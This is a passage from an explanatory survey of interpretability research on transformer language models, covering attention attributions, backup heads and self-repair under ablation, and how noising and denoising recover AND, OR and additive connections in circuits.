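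The frozen model also has to predict how the original model responds to changes. On 20 prompts, researchers ablated each feature and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. In a second test, they made the same change to both models. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The sizes of the effects were much further off than their directions, which the researchers suspect is due to the missing normalization. In this second test they froze the original model's attention patterns too, so the figures don't include any error from freezing attention.

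Chen and colleagues also freeze the MLP activations and trace credit between whole heads and MLPs. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, their scores had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with ablation effects among components in the same layer. But components with large contributions didn't always matter for the task. Components in layer 0 got a lot of credit on IOI prompts and almost as much on matched prompts without the task, while the known circuit components appeared much less often on the matched prompts. The method also divides a head's credit equally among its query, key and value inputs, though any such division is a convention where the inputs multiply each other.

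### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Four months after the attribution graphs, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added a way to explain the attention patterns. They write the stream at each position as a sum of features, using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe an activation with a few active features. Let fᵢ and gⱼ be the feature vectors at the query and key positions, with activations aᵢ and bⱼ. Substituting both sums into the score gives

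s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ fᵢᵀ M gⱼ + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Each term in the double sum, called a *QK attribution*, belongs to one query-side feature and one key-side feature. The method sorts these terms by size. By the argument about queries and keys above, each term is also minus the interaction of its two features on the score. The method can therefore list pairwise interactions directly, because a bilinear score has no interactions among three or more features if the normalization is still held fixed. The list can be long, since a hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs.

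A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine, but an edge between features several layers apart can run through too many chains of heads to check each one. Kamath and colleagues therefore place features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer, and compute how much each head contributes to that edge. However, edges through the MLPs then lose the linearity they had with transcoders.

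On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers found that "Sally" first attends to the "Aunt" before it, because "first name" features in the query match "title preceding name" features in the key. This moves information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". At the second "Aunt", the relevant heads respond both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. To check this, they removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of about 3–10% of heads and left the rest of the computation alone. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

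They needed that many heads partly because other heads seemed to compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't altering, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many. Freezing part of a model can therefore also test how much that part adapts.

The method gave similar explanations for other prompts:

- In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), "opposite" features in the query help determine where the relevant heads attend. Suppressing them made the model predict synonyms of "petit" such as "faible".
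- In a multiple-choice question, the heads that pick the answer match a "correct answer" feature in the key with a feature in the query for being about to answer such a question. Moving the "correct answer" feature to another option changed the model's choice. Reconstruction errors hid most of how the model had computed that feature.
- Asked whether a banana is yellow, the model uses one set of heads that attend when the colour and the object match and another set that attend when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No".

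On the banana prompt, changing "No" to "Yes" through the matching heads also took stronger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through the mismatching heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several matching heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that every check has to pass for the model to accept it, while one mismatch is enough to reject it. Acceptance would then work like an AND and rejection like an OR. The evidence is mixed, however, because the researchers could also flip the answer by scaling up the output of a single head of either kind.

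A QK attribution explains an attention score before the softmax is applied. In the worked example, the method would correctly attribute 4 points of the score to each upstream head, but it wouldn't show that removing either one barely changes the attention weight. Kamath and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that explaining why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it didn't attend to the others. Their method also computes the scores for those positions, but someone has to look through them by hand. They also left out the effect of position, which probably matters when a prompt contains several matching names and the model should use the latest.

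### Work since then

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, deal with the softmax directly. Their method, ACC++, splits each upstream component's output into pieces along the directions that a head uses for its scores, and estimates how much each piece affects the final attention weight. It then removes the piece with the highest estimate, recomputes the weight, and repeats this until the weight falls below a threshold. In the worked example, with a threshold of 0.6, it would remove both upstream heads, since the weight is still 0.982 after the first removal.

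For IOI in GPT-2 small, ACC++ produced graphs with an average of 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 for the earlier version, which used a linear function in place of the softmax. ACC++ also separates the pieces more finely, so the change in how it treats the softmax accounts for only part of the difference. It stops once attention to the chosen position has collapsed, so it can leave out further redundant contributions.

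Others have tried to find simpler units within the attention scores. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for small groups of directions in which queries and keys match on a recognizable property. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, replaces the attention layers with sparse attention features. These features become nodes in the graph alongside the MLP features, and each comes with a list of the query and key features that contribute most to its attention. The tool works on Qwen3-1.7B, which is more than ten times the size of GPT-2 small.

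Freezing is still common in new work. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) treats normalization, attention and the MLP nonlinearities as constants. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the approach to an image generator, also treats attention as constant and leaves for future research the question of why the model attends where it does.

Luger and colleagues used QK attributions to study whole heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found that explanations of single examples don't always generalize. The model's tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second part to the first. The attributions suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested every year in that range, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

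They also point out that a single head could attend to A if A is present and to B otherwise, by giving A the higher score. Removing A would then move the head's attention to B, which would have looked irrelevant in the intact model. Because they examined one pair of positions at a time, they couldn't see this competition and don't know how common it is.

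## Backup heads and self-repair

Whole heads can go unnoticed in the same way as the second position in that example. The first known case was the backup name movers in the IOI circuit.

### Removing the name movers

Most groups in the circuit contain several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated the three they had found (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) together, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching from each head to the logits with those three still ablated. Heads that had contributed slightly to the right answer were now its main contributors. The two negative name movers reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now increased it.

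The eight backup name movers are the heads that belonged to no other group and now had an effect above 2%, a threshold the researchers call arbitrary. Only four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to Mary and the first John and copy both. Head 11.2 favours John, and 9.7 attends to the second John.

Ablating heads one at a time hardly reveals the backup heads. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time. The figure rose to 94% when they ranked heads by how much that effect grew after the name movers were removed.

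Self-repair also affects edge scores. The score of the edge from head 8.6 to the query of 9.9 includes the responses of later heads, which may make the edge look less important than it is. But if we patch only the edge from 9.9 to the logits, the later heads still receive 9.9's original output and don't respond. So the scores of two edges on the same path can differ partly because only one of the tests allows repair.

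### Direct and total effects

Measuring self-repair requires separating a component's direct effect from its total effect. The *direct effect* is what the component's output adds to the metric with all other components held fixed. The *total effect* is the change in the metric when the component is ablated and everything downstream is allowed to respond. Self-repair is the part of the lost direct effect that does not appear in the total effect.

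Suppose head A directly contributes a to the logit difference and a later head B contributes b, which rises to b + r when A is removed. If nothing else responds, then

D(A) = a − r, D(B) = b, D(A, B) = a + b

so the interaction is exactly r. It doesn't depend on b. Head B could be a backup that contributes nothing in the intact model, or a suppressor with a negative b that suppresses less once A is gone. The interaction is the same, and only B's direct effect in the intact model tells the two cases apart.

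In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found both kinds of response in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the logit of the model's top token. They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

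For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. We might expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and can also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

To find out why, the researchers remeasured the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Many late MLP layers push the top token down in the intact model, and they did so less once the attention layer promoting that token was removed.

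Together these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. A straight-line fit between the removed layer's direct effect and the later response was closest at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the response there came from the MLPs.

McGrath and colleagues concluded that ranking circuit components by total effect doesn't fully reflect how the intact model computes its answer, and that the model may be especially likely to compensate when important components are ablated. But the compensation is usually incomplete, so the ranking still contains some signal. They also asked whether credit belongs to the layer that produces the effect in the intact model or to the ones that would replace it. Ablation alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on what we mean by responsibility.

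Self-repair doesn't require dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours spare capacity. The study found self-repair in this Chinchilla model, which DeepMind trained without dropout. Dropout may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2, as Wang and colleagues had suggested.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and both studies used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and focused on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count 0.3 as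 repaired.

Many heads in later layers showed repair, but it was partial on average and varied a lot between tokens. Sometimes ablating a head even improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how much ablation would change the logit. We therefore can't correct ablation scores by assuming that a fixed fraction of each effect is repaired.

Repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where attention and the MLP run in parallel and no later component can respond. It had to come from the final LayerNorm. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

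change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation scale after removal, S′, is smaller than the original scale, S, and everything left in the stream contributes more to the logit. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 15 × 0.02 = 0.30, and removing the head's rescaled effect subtracts 0.5 × 1.02 = 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

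For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to it.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm contributes around 30%, but this figure is rough. They calculated it as a share of each head's direct effect, after clipping each token's value to between 0 and 100%, yet elsewhere they describe it as a share of the repair. They treat it as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than a precise measurement. The choice of metric also matters, because the first term is proportional to the metric's original value. For IOI's average logit difference of 3.56, the same 2% rescaling restores only 0.07.

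Another part of the repair came from a few neurons in the last MLP layer that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

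The study gives no overall share for these neurons, and one would be hard to define. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the layer also make small changes that largely cancel out, so the biggest repairs can add up to more than the total repair. The neurons involved also differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

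Circuit discovery can probably tolerate partial self-repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest and will often stay near the top of the ranking. It is more likely to miss borderline components, and components in behaviours such as indirect object identification (IOI), where the repair is nearly complete.

### Copy suppression

Attention heads can cancel earlier contributions as well. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small on general web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war". When they removed everything the head does except this suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

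The negative name movers do the same in IOI, so they have less of a "Mary" prediction to suppress when the name movers are ablated. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and added up the changes in the direct effects of later heads. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total.

The backup name movers, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers copy it. When the name movers are removed, the backups attend to the name more and raise its logit. The weights connecting the two groups show the same pattern. The researchers also removed the direction that predicts "Mary" from the signal reaching later heads' queries, and most backup heads hardly responded, so they must rely on some other part of the name movers' output, which the study didn't identify.

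Suppression heads can also compensate for each other. Head 11.10 performs copy suppression too, so ablating head 10.7 leaves the prediction strong, and 11.10 suppresses it more.

### Layers that correct their predecessors

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of cancellation without ablating anything. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, they measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. A negative value means that two layers write in partly opposite directions.

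In five of the seven model families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart mostly had similarities near zero or above. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. In OLMo 7B, it was missing 5% of the way through pretraining and had begun to appear by 21%.

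The researchers then changed how much of one layer's contribution the next layer received. The next layer tended to write in the opposite direction, cancelling part of the contribution, and this effect grew roughly linearly as they amplified the contribution. When they removed it completely, the next layer often partly replaced it by writing in the same direction, especially early in the model.

This correction is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues used derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input and found that the next layer almost completely reverses some of the strongest directions in the previous layer's contribution and strengthens others. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they didn't test this directly.

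GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern, so it can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit. The researchers suspect that dropout prevents this form of correction rather than causing it. They also measured vectors rather than performance on a task, so we don't know how much of the repair in other studies comes from this mechanism. Still, the results show that later layers adjust to earlier ones in ordinary use.

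### Spare part, side effect or artefact

Self-repair may arise because training builds spare components in case others fail, but it's unclear what would reward this without dropout, since no prompt deletes a head. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training updates may sometimes break components, which would make spares useful, but they call this conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda found evidence that self-repair may not be a dedicated backup mechanism. The backup name movers also move names in ordinary text, so they aren't used only when other heads fail. They also started moving names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Several heads may be able to do the same job, with the earliest one doing it and leaving a signal that it's done. Ablating that head would also remove the signal, so a later head would do the job instead. This probably isn't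 how all heads work, since the researchers hadn't seen such repair for previous-token or induction heads.

An ablation compares only two states, so it can't show whether a later head switches on at some threshold or always adjusts in proportion to its input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested this by changing a component's activation gradually. The dose is 1 at the component's value on the current prompt, −1 at its value on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 at the midpoint. As the dose changes, a later component's contribution should stay flat and then rise if it is a backup with a threshold, or change linearly if it adjusts continuously.

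When name movers 9.6 and 9.9 were varied on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads that could respond did so linearly, and all seven supported the right answer more as the name movers' signal weakened. Head 11.10 responded nonlinearly because it gets much of the signal through head 10.7, and its response became linear when 10.7 was also controlled. In four larger models judging whether statements are true, 68 of 81 downstream directions had a reliable linear response, and 52 of those 68 moved in the opposite direction to the signal.

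Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent repair occurs when heads that already oppose the answer in the intact model come to oppose it less. Their results count against a threshold within the range they tested. But a head that contributes nothing in the intact model, and steadily more as the signal weakens, would also respond linearly, so linearity alone doesn't show that the head opposed the answer beforehand. Such a head would fit the finding that the name movers suppress the backups' attention to names.

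This experiment also bears on whether repair is an artefact of activations the model never normally produces. Ablation can create such activations. For example, mean-ablating head 9.6 moved its value outside the range between the two prompts' values for 40% of prompt pairs. But the later heads also responded when the doses stayed within that range, so unnatural values for the ablated head can't be the whole explanation. In the larger models, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses the researchers checked. This doesn't contradict the earlier estimate of 30%, because swapping in another prompt's value doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deletion does.

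Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured all three sources of repair on the same task. They zeroed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name on IOI prompts. Downstream changes restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 and changes in the remaining heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. So normalization plays a minor part in this model, and weaker copy suppression is an important source of repair but not the largest.

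They also checked whether the responses really protect the answer. In six Pythia models, they removed a similar amount of direct contribution and then held selected later heads at their intact-model outputs:

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Drop with normal response | Drop with backups held | Drop with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
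| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the ablation didn't lower the logit difference at all, and the loss appeared only when the researchers held the suppressors in place too. At 12B, much more of the loss reached the output even when the heads responded normally, and holding the backups in place increased the loss by another 0.30. Holding heads in place can also affect components after them, which may be why the drop at 2.8B is much larger than the contribution removed.

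On this task, then, the effect of a single ablation is closer to the direct effect in larger models. That may not hold for other behaviours, because McGrath and colleagues found 70% restoration for facts in a 7-billion-parameter model. Backups may also be harder to identify in larger models, since Gupta and colleagues needed one head to cover 90% of the positive attention response at 1 billion parameters but 34 heads at 12 billion.

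## AND, OR and additive connections, and what noising and denoising each find

The experiments on backup heads mostly removed components from a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that denoising, which restores components in a corrupted run, can reveal redundant components without removing anything else first. However, it misses components that work only in combination.

### Both procedures on both gates

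Their example has three components inside a larger model. A and B feed C, and only C connects to the output. A and B are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. Patching A alone has these results:

| Connection | Procedure | Input to C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | noising A | A off, B on | behaviour breaks |
| C = A AND B | denoising A | A on, B off | behaviour stays broken |
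| C = A OR B | noising A | A off, B on | behaviour continues |
| C = A OR B | denoising A | A on, B off | behaviour returns |

Patching B gives the same results, and patching C changes the output in every case. So with an AND connection, noising finds all three components and denoising finds only C. With an OR connection, the results are reversed.

Noising A and denoising B put C in the same state, with A off and B on. Their scores differ because noising compares that state with the clean run, where both inputs are on, and denoising compares it with the corrupted run, where both are off. An AND gate's output changes when the number of active inputs goes from two to one, while an OR gate's output changes when it goes from one to none.

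Heimersheim and Nanda also invent a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising finds both word embeddings, the head, and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head gives the neuron "Nobel" without "Peace".

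Restoring the neuron's output works because the saved value already reflects clean versions of everything before it. A successful denoising patch therefore doesn't mean that the component produces the behaviour alone. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such a patch as a cross-section of the circuit. Restoring two paths is enough (from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron), whereas an experiment that noises everything else has to leave three paths intact, including the path from the head to the neuron.

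### Overdetermination, preemption and non-transitivity

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces these difficulties to the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalized in 1973. On this theory, an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and wouldn't happen without it. Ablation tests the second condition, and it fails in the same cases as the theory.

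One such place is *overdetermination*. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Removing one rock would not have saved the bottle, so by this test neither rock mattered. Mueller's neural version has one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts country names. If either neuron alone can push that component close to its maximum, ablating one changes very little. In 2024 he noted that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that similar causes usually add up, which makes each one detectable.

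In *preemption*, Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Backup name movers and the Hydra effect are examples, because the main component produces the effect and also keeps the backup from producing it. Denoising doesn't reliably find such a backup, because it restores the backup's output from the clean run, when the main head was active. If that output is close to zero, restoring it has almost no effect. The OR gate in the table is different because both of its inputs are on in the clean run.

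Mueller therefore recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. For preemption, a researcher can also ablate the components already found and then search again, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers. Overdetermination is harder because there may be no known component to start from, so the researcher may have to search over sets of components.

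The last problem is that dependence isn't always *transitive*. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an edge can strongly affect the next component without affecting the output.

In Pythia-70M, which can continue numbered lists, Marks and colleagues had identified a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but their circuit had no edges leading into it. When Mueller used that feature's activation as the metric instead of the output, he found a chain of features for particular numbers in layer 0, sequences of numbers in layer 1, and increasing sequences in layer 2. Noising and denoising would both have missed this chain if scored at the output. But local metrics also pick up less relevant components. Mueller's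 circuit included features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may only reflect the texts he used.

### Which edges a circuit needs

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) turn the AND/OR distinction into a method for labelling edges. For a receiving component with several senders, they define each gate by how ablating senders changes the receiver's effect on the output. In an AND gate, ablating one sender nearly eliminates the effect, while in an OR gate the effect lasts until every sender is ablated. They call the additive case an ADDER gate.

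To measure completeness, Wang and colleagues remove a set K from both the circuit and the model. Chen and colleagues instead remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how far the output moves from the original, with a larger change counting as more complete. They do this because results for a few randomly chosen sets K are unstable. Over repeated runs with 30 sampled sets, the standard deviation was 0.6 to 0.7 for existing methods, compared with about 0.1 for the new measure.

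Faithfulness and this form of completeness require different edges. A faithfulness test corrupts everything outside the circuit, so the circuit must contain all the inputs to an AND gate but only one input to an OR gate. A completeness test removes the circuit and leaves the rest of the model clean. Removing one input disables an AND gate, but an OR gate keeps working until all its inputs are removed, so the circuit must contain all of them.

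| Smallest circuit that is | AND inputs | OR inputs | ADDER inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| faithful | all | any one | all |
| complete | any one | all | all |

Suppose a two-input AND gate and a two-input OR gate both feed an additive output, which makes six edges. The smallest faithful circuit omits one OR input, and the smallest circuit that passes the completeness test omits one AND input. Each has five edges, but the whole mechanism includes all six.

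This analysis assumes that the receiver connects directly to the output, as Chen and colleagues state in an earlier version of the paper. Most receivers in GPT-2 small also act through later components, so the rules can fail for them. For example, if the output is (A AND B) OR D and all three inputs are on, noising A has no effect, even though A is an input to an AND gate.

### What greedy search, gradients and learned masks recover

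Chen and colleagues apply these rules to three common ways of finding circuits. *Greedy search* tests edges in sequence and leaves out each one whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Their example is ACDC (Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which works backwards from the output. *Linear estimation*, such as edge attribution patching (EAP), uses gradients to score every edge as if all the others were intact. *Learned mask* methods, such as EdgePruning, train a number for each edge that determines whether it stays in the circuit, and they limit the circuit's size.

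Under noising, ACDC removes the first input to an OR gate that it tests, because doing so changes nothing, and keeps the second, because the gate now depends on it. Which input it keeps therefore depends on the order of testing. A learned mask also keeps only one input, since a second would make the circuit larger without improving faithfulness, and the mask's starting values influence which one it keeps. EAP discards both, because each appears to have no effect while the other is present.

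| Procedure | Method | AND edges found | OR edges found | ADDER edges found | Faithful | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | greedy search | all | some | all | yes | no |
| Noising | linear estimation | all | none | all | no | no |
| Noising | learned masks | all | some | all | yes | no |
| Denoising | greedy search | some | all | all | no | yes |
| Denoising | linear estimation | none | all | all | no | no |
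| Denoising | learned masks | some | all | all | no | yes |

Chen and colleagues confirmed these predictions on a one-layer toy transformer in which two heads form each kind of gate. The predictions hold only approximately for GPT-2 small, because few connections in real models are pure gates.

### Combining the two procedures

No row of the table has a "yes" in both of the last columns, so Chen and colleagues combine noising and denoising. Let x be the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one, and let M(x) be the model's output on x. Write C(x, x′) for the output on x when every edge outside circuit C carries its value from x′. For a given number of edges, they look for the circuit that minimizes

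D(M(x), C(x, x′)) + D(M(x′), C(x′, x))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two predictions of the next token differ.

The first term is ordinary faithfulness under noising. In the second, the circuit's edges start from the corrupted prompt and all other edges carry clean values. This term is small if the behaviour stays absent. If even one input to an OR gate were outside the circuit, its clean value would restore the behaviour, so the circuit has to include all of the gate's inputs.

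Each search method combines noising and denoising differently. ACDC adds the effects of removing an edge under noising and under denoising, then compares the sum with its threshold. EAP adds a gradient estimate from the clean run to one from the corrupted run. For EdgePruning, the researchers train two masks separately and average them, because the two objectives can interfere during joint training. Combining noising and denoising at most doubles the running time.

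They also build one circuit by noising alone and another by denoising alone. They label an edge AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both.

They then checked the labels on the IOI task by ablating one or two edges into the same receiver. The table gives the receiver's effect on the output, measured by KL divergence, with the interactions worked out from those values:

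| Label | Both edges intact | Only first intact | Only second intact | Neither intact | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 | +0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.00 | +0.03 |

These values match the definitions closely. They are summary figures, though, so they don't show how many individual pairs fit their label.

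### Results on GPT-2 small

The main experiments cover IOI, the greater-than task with years, and syntactic agreement, where the model should continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves" instead of "herself". For each task, Chen and colleagues built circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges with ACDC, EAP and EdgePruning.

To test completeness, they removed each circuit from the model and measured the accuracy that was left. Lower is better here:

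| IOI circuit removed | Noising | Denoising | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, 100 edges | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ACDC, 5,000 edges | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| EAP, 100 edges | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| EAP, 5,000 edges | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| EdgePruning, 100 edges | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| EdgePruning, 5,000 edges | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The combined circuits do more damage than the noising circuits, and EAP improves the most, as we would expect if it had been missing OR gates altogether. But denoising alone does nearly as well, so it accounts for most of the improvement. The improvement also follows partly from the objective, because its second term rewards almost the same thing that the completeness test measures.

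The benefit of the combination is clearer when we also consider faithfulness. Denoising circuits are much less faithful than noising circuits of the same size, while combined circuits are about as faithful as noising ones. With EAP, the combined circuits are clearly more faithful. The earlier version of the paper concedes that, without a general gain in faithfulness, it's hard to show directly that the new circuits are better.

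One possible use is removing unwanted behaviour. In a small test on a dataset of harmful responses, the intact model reproduced them with 93% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 29% after removing an EAP circuit, 31% after removing an EdgePruning circuit, and 13% after removing a combined circuit. The test didn't measure the effect on the model's other abilities.

If noising methods pick OR inputs arbitrarily, their circuits should also vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues built 30 circuits with different random seeds and computed the Hamming distance between each pair, the number of edges on which the two circuits disagree. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the combined method lowered the average distance by 22 edges with ACDC, 90 with EdgePruning and 5 with EAP. At 5,000 edges, the reductions were 127, 510 and 15. The small reductions for EAP fit this explanation, since EAP drops all the inputs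 of an OR gate rather than picking among them arbitrarily. Chen and colleagues report only the reductions, so we don't know what share of the variation the combined method removed.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that ACDC circuits for the same task vary. They built 75 circuits for their copying task in five Pythia models, using tokens of different frequencies and repeating each search three times. The edges differed, but in every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared across most of the frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They suggest that ACDC has to select among redundant edges and that small differences in the prompts can change which ones it selects. They recommend keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. This makes circuits more stable but could remove an OR gate completely. If a gate has three inputs and each run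 keeps one at random, each input appears in only about a third of the runs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a problem of identifiability, because when several mechanisms are each sufficient, several explanations fit the results of the usual experiments equally well. To address overdetermination, it proposes a wider range of targeted interventions, which is also the reason for adding denoising to noising.

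### Which heads the gates connect

Chen and colleagues compared the labelled edges from ACDC with the known groups of heads in the IOI circuit. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, such as S-inhibition and induction heads feeding name movers. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, or several S-inhibition heads feeding one backup name mover. This makes sense if heads with the same function can replace each other and heads with different functions supply different necessary information.

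ADDER gates tended to span more layers and combine early and late functions. They also connected the three name movers to the output, which fits the nearly additive drops that Gong and colleagues measured for these heads.

The pattern for AND and OR comes from inspecting one method's circuits on one task, without counting exceptions or comparing the result with randomly assigned labels. The apparent frequency of each gate also depends on the search method. In combined IOI circuits of 100 edges, ADDER edges made up roughly a third of the total with ACDC and 66% with EdgePruning.

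### How far to trust the labels

The labels depend on the relative sizes of the noising and denoising circuits. If the denoising circuit is too small, it omits some additive edges, which then appear only in the noising circuit and are labelled AND. If it is too large, it includes additive edges that the noising circuit lacks, and these are labelled OR. Chen and colleagues tested this by holding a noising circuit at 100 edges and varying the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. The edges' behaviour best matched their labels at ratios between 1.03:1 and 1.12:1, and they settled on equal sizes.

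Equal sizes have a side effect. Two circuits of the same size always have the same number of edges that the other lacks, so the procedure produces as many AND labels as OR labels whatever the model computes. (The counts can differ within the combined circuit, which need not contain all of these edges.)

The scheme also has no label for XOR. Switching one input of an XOR gate always changes its output, so noising and denoising would each find both edges. The edges would then be labelled ADDER, although their effects are far from additive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify XOR, but argue that three labels are enough to cover every edge in the two circuits. Even if every edge gets a label, some of those labels may be wrong.

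A label also describes a single edge and doesn't identify its partner. Two AND edges into the same head might depend on each other, or each might depend on something else.

Thresholds discard more information. If the cut-off is 0.10, an edge that causes a drop of 0.09 under noising and a gain of 0.11 under denoising gets the label OR, and so does an edge with effects of 0 and 0.50. Measuring the interaction would show that the first edge is nearly additive and the second is strongly redundant.

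Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* where the first step gives "Simba" and the second gives "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets, replacing the neurons' values with those from the first-step question. In 28 cases, patching all 12 made the model prefer the first-step answer. In 17 of these, at least two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to do this, which looks like an OR.

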